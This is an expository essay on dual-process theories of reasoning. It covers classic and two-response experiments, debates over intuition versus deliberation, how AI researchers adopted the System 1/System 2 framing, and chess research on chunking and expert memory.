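# Fast and Slow Thinking as a Model for AI: Dual-Process Theory, Expert Skill and the Design of AI Inference

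## Two kinds of thinking, and how AI took up the idea

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways, one fast, automatic and intuitive, the other slow, deliberate and effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea under the names System 1 and System 2. AI researchers have borrowed it to describe and design programs that pair quick learned responses with slower, step-by-step computation.

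The usual illustration is a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and Shane Frederick explained that the wrong answer is attractive because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and because 10 cents is about the right size. According to the post, they found that most people get the problem wrong. The problem became part of a three-question test that Frederick designed to measure the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first response that comes to mind (*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, 2005).

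The 10-cent answer takes no effort, and few people could say where it came from. Checking it means holding several amounts in mind and adding them up. Dual-process theorists think this difference appears in much of human reasoning.

### Where the labels came from

The modern theories of reasoning grew out of laboratory work in the 1970s. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed one of the first in 1975, drawing on a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that around 10% of people choose correctly. People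 typically choose A alone or A and 3, the cards named in the rule. When asked why, they appeal to the logic of the task, and Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which anyone said they chose cards because they matched the rule. Wason and Evans took this as a sign that one process had made the choice and another had justified it.

Over the next decades psychologists proposed many similar theories, each with its own pair of names. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, lists fourteen pairs, including automatic and controlled, experiential and rational, and associative and rule-based. In 1999 Keith Stanovich had put the dozen or so theories then in circulation into one table, with the neutral headings "System 1" and "System 2" so as not to favour any of them. Kahneman adopted the headings, and the 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised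 them.

### Defining features and mere correlates

Stanovich came to regret that readers treated his table of commonly reported contrasts as a definition, as if a thought had to be fast, unconscious, associative and error-prone all at once to belong to System 1. In their 2013 paper, Evans and Stanovich use only a few of the features to define the two kinds of processing, which they call Type 1 and Type 2. The other features often accompany the defining ones but don't have to.

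| Status | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; supports hypothetical thinking |
| **Correlate** | Fast | Slow |
| | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| | Parallel | Serial |
| | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| | Biased responses | Normatively correct responses |
| | Tied to context | Abstract |
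| | Automatic | Controlled |
| | Associative | Rule-based |
| | Decides from experience | Decides by weighing consequences |
| | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |
| **Added by some two-system theories** | Evolved early; similar to animal cognition | Evolved late; distinctively human |

A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. For example, literate adults who glance at a street sign read it whether or not they want to. Type 2 processing draws on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Stanovich calls its central operation *cognitive decoupling*, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the real world to reason about what would follow from it. A simple example is supposing that the ball costs 5 cents and then adding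 up the total.

Speed and correctness are correlates of the two types of processing, not defining features. A person can apply an explicit rule in working memory quickly and casually, and this is still Type 2 processing. Intuition does well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where a person has had long practice with useful cues and nobody is manipulating those cues. It does badly where the cues are missing or where someone has arranged them for profit, as a supermarket may in its floor layout. Deliberation can also lead to biased answers, and Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, argue from recent experiments that more deliberation does not always help.

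Evans and Stanovich do not use consciousness to define the two types of processing, though it is the most tempting of the correlates to treat as a definition. They avoid it partly because definitions of consciousness are disputed and partly because both types have conscious and nonconscious aspects. Kahneman, by contrast, linked System 2 with "the subjective experience of agency, choice, and concentration", a line that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes.

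Evans and Stanovich's sorting answers a well-known objection. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six independent either-or contrasts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and that a strict two-system theory would permit only two of them. Real thinking is more mixed than that. Evans and Stanovich reply that they know of no theory that requires perfect alignment, and that a single property is enough to separate two types if it is both necessary and sufficient. The reply works, but it leaves a rather thin account of Type 1. The category includes emotional responses, innate modules, conditioned habits and rules practised until they become automatic, and their shared property is autonomy. Evans had already stated the sceptic's version in 2008: "There is one conscious working memory system and everything else."

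This variety is the main reason Evans and Stanovich gave up the "System" labels. "System 1" sounds like one mechanism with one set of properties, but it covers many mechanisms. Evans notes that even their evolutionary ages differ, since vision is relatively old and language is recent. Stanovich for a time preferred TASS, "the autonomous set of systems". The "System" labels were also ambiguous. Some authors used them to mean two minds with separate evolutionary histories, while others, including Kahneman, meant little more than two sorts of processing. The older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" imply only that the processing differs in kind and leave open how many brain systems carry it out.

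### Two ways of fitting them together

Theorists also disagree about how the two types of processing interact. In a *default-interventionist* theory, Type 1 processing quickly produces a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes to check or replace it. On this view, a person who says "10 cents" either never started the check or didn't complete it. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all hold versions of this theory. In a *parallel-competitive* theory, such as Steven Sloman's from 1996, both types of processing start at the same time and each produces an answer, and any conflict is settled afterwards. Sloman's evidence included cases in which people feel drawn to an intuitive answer while knowing that a rule contradicts it.

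Evans and Stanovich raise two difficulties for the parallel layout. Type 1 processing is usually much quicker, so for both answers to count, "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse to arrive". The more basic difficulty, in their view, is that working memory is too scarce to use on every question. A default-interventionist mind uses it only when difficulty, novelty and motivation together call for it. But before it does the slow reasoning that would reveal a mistake, such a mind needs some way to tell which default answers to check. Designers of AI systems that keep a fast answer in reserve face the same problem.

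### Some terms from AI

A *neural network* is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Training changes the weights, example by example, until the network gives useful outputs. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. In an ordinary network, a pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the input is easy or hard.

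*Search* means choosing by generating possible continuations and comparing them. A game program that searches tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, building a branching tree of positions. It plays the move that leads to the best results in the tree. With more time, it can examine more branches.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further, usually by rewarding correct results, to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer.

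### The idea enters AI

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied the comparison to game playing. It likened a neural network that chooses a move without lookahead to System 1, and tree search to System 2. In its account of how people learn a board game, intuition picks out a few lines worth analysing, and repeated analysis improves the intuition, which then guides better analysis. Many game-learning programs of the time had only the intuitive part, a network with no slower process to find better moves for it to learn from. Anthony and colleagues added tree search for this purpose in a program for the board game Hex.

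On 11 December 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), made the distinction the theme of a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), put "Current DL" under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. Bengio thought deep learning had so far done best at perception and other tasks that people perform intuitively, and had yet to achieve reasoning, planning and an understanding of causes. Bengio expected neural networks themselves to gain these abilities, using attention mechanisms, which let a network concentrate its computation on a few concepts at a time.

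In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, a paper for the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) from IBM and several universities proposed a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI programs apply logic, search and planning to explicitly stated knowledge. The group wanted to combine the two approaches, whereas Bengio hoped to extend machine learning. They acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect, because human intuition includes common sense and a rough grasp of cause and effect, and they saw neither in the machine learning of 2020.

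Much of the paper consists of open questions. People can do only one demanding piece of reasoning at a time, and Booch and colleagues asked whether that is "a bug or a feature" and whether a machine should copy it. They also asked what should make a system switch from fast to slow thinking, and suggested that it could switch when it finds no fast solution, when the stakes are high, or when it needs to explain its decision to someone else. People who practise a hard task, such as reading, often come to do it easily, so Booch and colleagues asked when a machine should hand a problem back from slow thinking to fast. Their programme later led to SOFAI, an architecture with separate fast and slow solvers.

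By 2026 the terms System 1 and System 2 were in common use in both textbooks and the industry press. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, relates System 1 to learning and System 2 to planning, and finds "at least a crude similarity" between human and artificial thought. Lee (2026) reports in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, describes AI as moving from System 1 pattern recognition toward System 2 as language models develop into reasoning models.

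Writers on AI share the terms "System 1" and "System 2" but disagree on what they refer to. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls language models in general "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce their output one token after another. Roitman reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one forward pass or a few, such as whether an email is spam or which tool a program should call next. Roitman reports that these models typically take 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model. An ordinary language model that answers without a chain of thought is therefore System 1 by Chi's definition and System 2 by Roitman's.

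Roitman offers the labels only as an analogy for sorting models by their pattern of computation, which is a sensible use for an engineer concerned with latency. The analogy does not make a language model a Type 2 reasoner in the psychologists' sense, because slowness and serial output are only correlates of Type 2 thinking. Evans and Stanovich's definition would require something that functions as working memory and a way to keep suppositions separate from information about the actual world. A model can write a two-hundred-word product description, one token at a time, with no obvious need for either.

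## What experiments show about intuition and deliberation

According to default-interventionist theories, when a problem suggests a tempting wrong answer, people who get it right think of the wrong answer first and then correct it by slower reasoning. Psychologists gathered a good deal of evidence that fits this account before they found a way to test whether the wrong answer came first.

### The classic evidence

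*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) uses a problem with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A player draws one marble from either tray and wins a prize if it is red. Which tray should the player choose?

The small tray has one red marble in 10, a 10% chance of drawing red. The large tray has nine in 100, a 9% chance. Yet people often prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. Counting red marbles would work if both trays held the same number of white ones, but the large tray has 91 and the small tray has 9.

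On the traditional account, Type 1 processing produces the preference for nine over one. Comparing the proportions takes effortful Type 2 processing, which most people avoid, so they keep their first answer. The account covers only problems like this one, in which a quick answer conflicts with a rule of logic or probability, and not judgments that adults easily get right at once, such as that 9 is more than 1.

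Several findings seemed to support the view that deliberation corrects mistaken intuitions. People who solved problems with a tempting wrong answer tended to take longer than people who gave that answer, and they scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Experimenters also tried to restrict deliberation by setting a time limit or by imposing a memory load, which means giving participants something unrelated to remember while they reasoned. Both methods often made correct answers less common. In 2005, for example, Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that people judging whether arguments were valid made more mistakes under time pressure.

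But as Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out in *Fast logic?*, none of this shows that people who got the right answer had started with the wrong one. Someone who takes a long time over the marbles may have been comparing proportions from the start, without ever favouring the large tray, and a time limit would lower that person's accuracy too. Frederick had reported that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem often considered 10 cents first. He based this on what they said and what they scribbled in the margin, but gave no figures for how often it happened.

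The link with cognitive ability also has other possible explanations. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) notes that education or temperament might make people both more reflective and better informed about the relevant rules. *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) examines people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. It concludes that cognitive ability and thinking style have different mechanisms for influencing how people resolve conflicts between belief and logic, so a correlation with test scores doesn't by itself point to slow correction.

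### Asking for two answers

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced a more direct test in 2011, the *two-response method*. Participants read a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, as quickly as possible. They then see the same problem again and can think for as long as they like before giving a final answer. Experimenters usually ask for a confidence rating after each answer.

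Each pair of answers falls into one of four patterns. For a problem with a tempting wrong answer, default-interventionist theory suggests that most people will start with the wrong answer and then either keep it or correct it, rather than being right both times with nothing to correct.

Thompson and colleagues found that people spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first. The traditional account is that most errors come from a failure to deliberate, which explains people who stay wrong more easily than people who stay right. Some participants may have ignored the instruction, though, and worked out their "first" answer. Thompson and colleagues asked participants whether the first answer really was the first to come to mind, but people may not know.

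Bago and De Neys therefore ran four experiments with increasingly strict controls. In the first, they only told participants to answer quickly. They added a tight deadline in the second and a memory load in the third, and combined the two in the fourth. Participants judged syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and solved base-rate problems.

In a base-rate problem, a stereotype suggests one answer and the sizes of two groups suggest another. Suppose 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers attend an event, and all we know about one guest is that the guest is strong. Is this person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? The stereotype suggests a boxer. But even if all five boxers are strong, the guest is more likely to be a technician as long as at least six technicians are strong.

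Participants often gave the correct answer the first time, quickly and with high confidence, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. The results also hardly varied across the four experiments. If participants had reached their correct first answers by deliberating, a deadline and a memory load together should have prevented many of them.

De Neys reports the same pattern in later studies by several groups, where people who were right after deliberating had often been right at the start. On the harder problems, however, only a minority ended up right, and most of the others gave the tempting wrong answer both before and after deliberating.

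Results differ on how often people who reach the right answer had it from the start. Lawson and colleagues ran a small two-response test of the bat-and-ball problem with 88 people. Only 8 (9%) were right the first time, and 28 (32%) were right after reflection, so at least 20 of those 28 had started with a wrong answer. The test had no deadline or memory load, which if anything gave participants more chance to work out the answer before their first response. By contrast, De Neys cites two-response studies in which people who solved the problem had often solved it at once. This may depend a good deal on who takes part and how the experimenter asks the question.

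### How much speed matters

The main experiment by Lawson and colleagues measured the effect of speed on a larger scale. They gave 1,706 people twelve statistical problems, two for each of six well-known biases. They told some participants to give the first answer that came to mind, some to reflect deeply, and some simply to give their best answer. Another group could win a 50-cent bonus for answering a randomly chosen question correctly.

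| Condition | Correct answers | Typical time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer fast | 52.2% | 25 seconds |
| Told to give their best answer | 58.9% | 33 seconds |
| Offered a bonus | 60.6% | 35 seconds |
| Told to reflect | 61.6% | 41 seconds |

In the study by Lawson and colleagues, people told to reflect had a success rate of 62%, and people told to hurry had a success rate of 52%. De Neys treats the gap as the effect of constraining deliberation, and argues that the 52% shows how often people can find the supposedly deliberate answer by intuition. The figures only partly support this. The hurried group's success rate was 6.7 points below that of people who answered without either instruction. The hurried group also had no deadline and took about 25 seconds over a typical problem, which includes reading it but leaves time for some reasoning.

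The experiment is better evidence about the value of slowing down. Telling people to reflect raised accuracy by only 2.7 points over ordinary answering, and the gain was no longer statistically significant once Lawson and colleagues controlled for participants' prior knowledge of statistics. Hurrying reduced accuracy most on problems like the one with the marble trays. Larger rewards don't seem to improve accuracy much either. In a Nairobi study that Lawson and colleagues describe, Enke and colleagues offered people the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. Participants took much longer, but their accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The exception was Frederick's reflection test, where scores rose from around 35% to 48%.

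Speed has an even smaller average effect on cooperation. *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) reviews experiments in which participants could benefit others at a cost to themselves, and the selfish choice always paid more. Rand hypothesises that intuition favours whatever is usually in a person's interest in everyday life, where reputation and repeated dealings reward cooperation, while deliberation favours whatever is in their interest in the situation at hand. Across 91 experiments, cooperation was 3.1 percentage points higher in conditions that encouraged intuition. Without the experiments that manipulated emotion, the difference fell to 1.6 points. Rand warns that participants in such studies often misunderstand the task or ignore the manipulation. These problems could hide a larger effect, but the measured one is far too small to support the view that people are generous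 when they act on intuition and selfish when they deliberate.

### Doubts about wrong answers

Other experiments test whether people who get the answer wrong have any sense that it is wrong. Psychologists call this *conflict detection*. The experiments compare a conflict problem, in which the tempting answer is wrong, with a control problem, in which the same temptation leads to the right answer.

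For the marbles, De Neys suggests a control version with 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of nine. The large tray then has both more red marbles and a better chance of drawing one (11% against 10%). A person who looks only at the number of red marbles should choose the large tray just as easily in both versions. But in studies of this kind, people who give the wrong answer to the conflict problem typically take longer over it and feel less confident than they do with the control. The difference also appears when a deadline and a memory load give people little chance to deliberate. De Neys concludes that these people process the correct answer to some degree even though they don't give it.

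Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports two experiments in which people were slower and less confident on conflicting base-rate problems, whichever answer they chose. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain during base-rate problems and found early signs of sensitivity to the conflict. Bago and De Neys describe a study by Handley and colleagues that asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when the conclusion's logic conflicted with its believability, although they had no reason to consider the logic.

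The pattern extends beyond logic and probability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) applied the two-response method to twenty such questions, with a deadline and a memory load for the first answer. Some people noticed the mistake at once. Those who missed it were less confident than people answering the undistorted question. Both effects depended on how closely the false name resembled the true one. Moses, for example, is a more convincing substitute for Noah than Goliath is.

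Not everyone accepts this evidence. De Neys acknowledges several studies that failed to find the effect. *The temporal dynamics of base rate neglect*, by Travers, Rolison and Feeney, is subtitled "People may not be intuitive statisticians after all". Even where the effect appears, lower confidence shows only that something about the problem made the person less sure of the answer, not that the person compared 1/10 with 9/100.

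Participants in Bago and De Neys's experiments who were less confident in their first answer tended to spend longer on the second and were more likely to change it, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. Doubt could therefore help prompt people to stop and think.

### The case against exclusivity

De Neys combines these results to argue against what he calls *exclusivity*, the assumption that one of the two answers in a conflict problem can be reached only by deliberating. Exclusivity implies that anyone who picks the small tray must have deliberated, but not that intuition is always wrong or deliberation always right.

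Theories of moral and social choice have made the same assumption. One influential theory holds that people intuitively refuse to harm one person to save five, and accept the sacrifice only after deliberate calculation. In two-response studies, people who finally accept the sacrifice have typically accepted it in their first answer too. De Neys reports a similar result for selfish and cooperative choices. He concludes that intuition can often produce both answers, and that correction by deliberation happens but is the exception.

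A defender of exclusivity can reply that participants may have deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys accepts that this is always possible, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how large a memory load separates intuition from deliberation. In that sense, no experiment can refute exclusivity. But the classic evidence for the traditional account comes from studies that used the same deadlines and memory loads, so that evidence is much weaker if those methods don't suppress deliberation.

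A middle position is that deadlines and loads reduce deliberation without eliminating it. Accuracy should then fall somewhat while many answers remain correct, which is roughly what experimenters find. But if this were the whole explanation, tighter constraints should remove more of the correct answers, and De Neys reports that shorter deadlines and heavier loads typically leave the results unchanged. Exclusivity is therefore unlikely to hold for the problems psychologists have tested, though the bat-and-ball results of Lawson and colleagues suggest that correction is more common on some problems than De Neys allows.

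De Neys also argues that exclusivity makes it hard to explain how people know when to start deliberating. His argument doesn't require giving up the distinction between intuition and deliberation, and he says it applies equally to single-process and dual-process theories.

### Are there two kinds of process at all?

Other critics reject the two-way division itself. Keren and Schul wrote in 2009 that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity" and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. In 2011 Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so a single theory can cover both. Melnikoff and Bargh objected in 2018 that the features people associate with each type of thinking, such as speed and lack of effort, don't reliably occur together.

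Evans and Stanovich had answered much of this in 2013. They conceded that theorists had used too many vague labels, but their narrower definition already allows a process to have one typical feature, such as speed, without the others. They also complained that critics treat all dual-process theories as one. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's point about rules does little to weaken the narrower definition, since Evans and Stanovich don't define Type 2 processing by its use of rules. A person could follow one rule automatically and need working memory to apply another.

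Some critics say that fast and slow thinking are the ends of a continuum. Evans and Stanovich respond by separating *types* of processing from *modes*. Modes are styles of deliberate (Type 2) thinking, such as careful or casual, and they vary by degree. On this view, differences of degree within deliberate reasoning are not evidence against a difference in kind between deliberate reasoning and autonomous processing. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can attribute almost any gradual difference to mode.

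Evans and Stanovich cite evidence from experiments, tests of individual differences and neuroscience, though the experimental evidence looks weaker since the two-response studies. The debate mostly lacked precision. A verbal theory can accommodate slower answers, faster answers and changes of mind without specifying how large these effects should be. Several recent studies have therefore turned the competing ideas into mathematical models and compared how well they fit people's choices, response times and confidence.

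### One model for both kinds of decision

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people a stock-picking game. In each of 60 problems, four experts predicted whether each of two stocks would do well, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect.

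In one problem, the best expert, who is right 94% of the time, recommends both stocks, A and B. The second expert (79%) recommends only B, while the third (73%) and fourth (63%) recommend only A. Someone using a simple strategy called take-the-best follows the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other, and so chooses B. Counting recommendations favors A, three to two. Weighting each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing also favors A, because the experts who prefer A contribute 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.36, against 0.29 for B.

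If deliberation were a different process from intuition, people told to deliberate should use such step-by-step strategies more. The rival model in the study works in parallel, representing the experts and stocks as connected nodes in a network. Each expert's node raises the activation of a stock the expert recommends and lowers the activation of one the expert doesn't, and the stocks' nodes affect the experts' nodes in turn. The model updates all the activations repeatedly until they settle, then picks the stock with the higher activation. The number of updates predicts how long a person will take, and the final difference between the stocks' activations predicts how confident the person will be.

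The instructions changed how long people took and how deliberate their decisions felt, but not the mix of strategies they used. The network model fitted most people best in both groups, and it predicted response times and confidence better for people who were deliberating. Deliberation also brought choices closer to the statistically best answer.

This is good evidence that slower, more reflective decisions need not involve a new procedure, but only for a limited kind of task. All the information stayed on the screen, so participants had little to hold in working memory, and they didn't have to reason about hypothetical situations. Evans and Stanovich could say that the instructions changed participants' mode of thinking but not its type.

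*Computational models of dual system reasoning* (Purcell, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) fits six models to data from two-response experiments, which bear more directly on the original dispute. In these models, evidence for the logical answer and evidence for the tempting one build up separately, and the first to reach a threshold determines the response. In the simplest model, the same process with the same settings produces both the first and second answers. Other versions allow the settings to change when people deliberate. The simplest model fit best for around 70% of participants. For a minority, the best fit came from a model in which the threshold for the second answer depended on confidence in the first. Purcell and colleagues call these results preliminary.

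### When more thinking doesn't help

A related model explains how a person can think for longer and still be wrong. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, gave 151 people 240 base-rate problems each. In most earlier studies, the group sizes and the description either conflicted completely or didn't conflict at all. Beucler and colleagues varied the two groups' sizes in small steps and used language models to measure how strongly each description suggested one group over the other.

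Their model combines the two sources of information into one signal:

signal = (weight on stereotype × strength of stereotype) + (weight on base rate × strength of base rate)

The signal pushes a running total toward one answer or the other, with some random variation. The person responds when the total reaches the threshold for either answer. Deliberating longer means setting the thresholds further apart, so the person collects more evidence before answering.

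An example with invented numbers shows how badly wrong weights can change a judgment. In the problem with 995 technicians and 5 boxers, evidence can be measured in log odds, with positive numbers favouring "boxer". The base rate contributes ln(5/995), or about −5.3. If the description contributes +2, giving both their full weight yields −3.3, which favours "technician". A person who gives the base rate only a fifth of its proper weight gets 2 − 1.06 = +0.94, which favours "boxer".

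In the simplest version of such a model, with one unit of random variation, the chance of reaching the answer the signal favours is 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵛᵏ), where *v* is the strength of the signal and *k* is the distance to each threshold. This person answers "boxer" 87% of the time with thresholds at distance 1, and 98% of the time at distance 2. Longer deliberation reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the weights, so it makes this person more likely to give the wrong answer.

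Most participants did give too much weight to stereotypes. Beucler and colleagues found that 54% relied mainly on the stereotype, 17% mainly on the base rates, and 28% used both more evenly. *Thinking in Vain*, a 2026 preprint on the same experiment, attributes choice, confidence and response time to one signal, the evidence as each person weights it, so people take longest when that evidence is nearly balanced. It adds that people whose weights are wrong also deliberate at the wrong times, because the problems that feel difficult to them aren't the ones where further thought would help most.

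The preprint tested the model's prediction about longer thinking against other experiments, with 2,428 participants in all. Among highly biased people, taking longer did not substantially increase the chance of correcting a wrong answer. According to Beucler and De Neys, the people who benefited were mostly those with lower levels of bias. Participants in such experiments decide for themselves how long to think, and those who take longest may differ in other ways from those who answer quickly. We therefore can't infer exactly what would happen if an experimenter made the same people think for longer.

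Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick's 59 studies, which had 72,310 participants and mostly used the bat-and-ball problem, give independent support. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), the wrong intuition often survives whatever reflection the experimenters can prompt. Many people kept their answer even when faced with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that initial conclusions "can be very sticky", even when people had given them very little thought. The people who kept their wrong answer had a chance to reflect and a reason to change their minds, so a failure to start deliberating can't fully explain their mistakes.

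### What remains of the distinction

Experiments have cast doubt on the idea that people generally reach correct answers by correcting fast mistakes. Evans and Stanovich's definition doesn't depend on that idea, because it doesn't include correctness. There is still a practical difference between answers that people can give under time pressure with their memory occupied and answers that they can't. Researchers haven't settled whether this difference reflects two kinds of process or one process running for longer. Single-process models have done well on the few tasks where researchers have compared them with dual-process models.

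The laboratory problems are also unusually short. Picking the right tray requires only one comparison of two simple fractions, which many adults have practised enough to do quickly. Beucler and De Neys contrast multiplying 3 by 4 with multiplying 34 by 27. Few people know the second product by heart, so most have to work it out in steps and keep track of the intermediate results. The two-response studies provide no evidence that they could skip these steps.

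Prior knowledge seems to matter more than an instruction to slow down. At least a day before their main experiment, Lawson and colleagues asked participants simple questions about the same statistical rules, without the tempting wrong answers. Among people who later answered at their own pace, those who had missed both questions on a rule solved 26.5% of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 68.5% for those who had answered both correctly. Some of this 42-point difference reflects general ability, since knowing the other rules also predicted better results.

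Lawson and colleagues suggest that the effect of speed depends on how well a person knows the relevant rule. People who don't know the rule will do badly at any speed, and experts can answer well immediately. Extra time should mainly help people in between, who know the rule but need some effort to recall and apply it. Teaching can apparently move people along this scale. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) briefly taught people the logic behind base-rate and similar problems, then used the two-response method to see which of their answers had improved. People's first answers improved, and the researchers concluded that the training had strengthened their logical intuitions.

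## How experts recognise what to do: chunks, templates and search

Psychologists have studied chess more closely than almost any other skill, partly because ratings measure a player's strength precisely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began much of this work with a study published in 1946, in which players of different strengths thought aloud while choosing a move. Masters considered no more moves than weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they found good moves much sooner, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. In de Groot's judgment, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

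### The five-second test

De Groot found a clearer difference in a memory test. Players looked at an unfamiliar position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest participant, about as good as a strong club player, placed barely 50% correctly.

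Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong club player (Class A in the American system) and a beginner, showing them each position for five seconds. On middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the same pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A better general memory therefore can't explain the master's results.

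Chase and Simon based their explanation on the small capacity of working memory, which they called short-term memory. If a master can hold only about five items but remembers 20 or more pieces, each item must be a group of four or five pieces, which they called a *chunk*. A chunk is a familiar pattern in long-term memory that a person recognises as one unit, much as a reader recognises a whole word. On this theory, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the player uses the label to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

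To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon gave the players a second task, in which they copied a position onto an empty board and could look at the original as often as they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, but took about three seconds when they looked back at the original. In the memory task, Chase and Simon then counted two pieces placed less than two seconds apart as part of the same chunk, and took a longer pause as the start of a new one.

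They tested this rule by checking whether successive pieces attacked or defended one another, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type. Pieces separated by short pauses had several of these relations much more often than chance would predict, while for pieces separated by long pauses the relations were close to chance. The pattern for short pauses was very similar in copying and in recall, with a correlation of 0.89.

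| Middle-game positions | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces correct after five seconds | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Average pieces per chunk in recall | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Average chunks recalled per position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

These results only partly match the theory. The master's chunks were larger, but only slightly. The master also recalled more chunks, although Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall about the same number. They suggested that the master might group chunks together, or might use general knowledge of chess to work out where some pieces should be.

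The experiment was also very small. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, note that the only master was not playing much at the time and did worse than other masters on similar tests. Players picked up several pieces at once, so the number they could hold in one hand may have limited how large a chunk appeared to be. Other researchers have since found similar chunks by different methods, such as asking players to draw boundaries around the groups they see on a diagram.

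### From a pattern to a move

More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, the pieces around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. To estimate how many such patterns a master needs, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP in 1973. MAPP identified patterns on the board through a branching series of tests and stored their labels in a simulated short-term memory of limited size. It recalled more pieces than a Class A player but fewer than a master. Extrapolating from its results, Simon and Gilmartin estimated that a master needs 10,000 to 100,000 patterns.

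Later writers often replace this range with a single figure, 50,000. Nobody has counted a master's chunks, and the estimate depends on how MAPP stores and recognises patterns. Simon and Chase compared the number to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years. In the theory, learning one chunk takes about eight seconds, so learning 50,000 would take only about 111 hours. If these figures are right, players must spend most of the ten years on other things, such as meeting the patterns often enough to remember them and learning how to respond to them.

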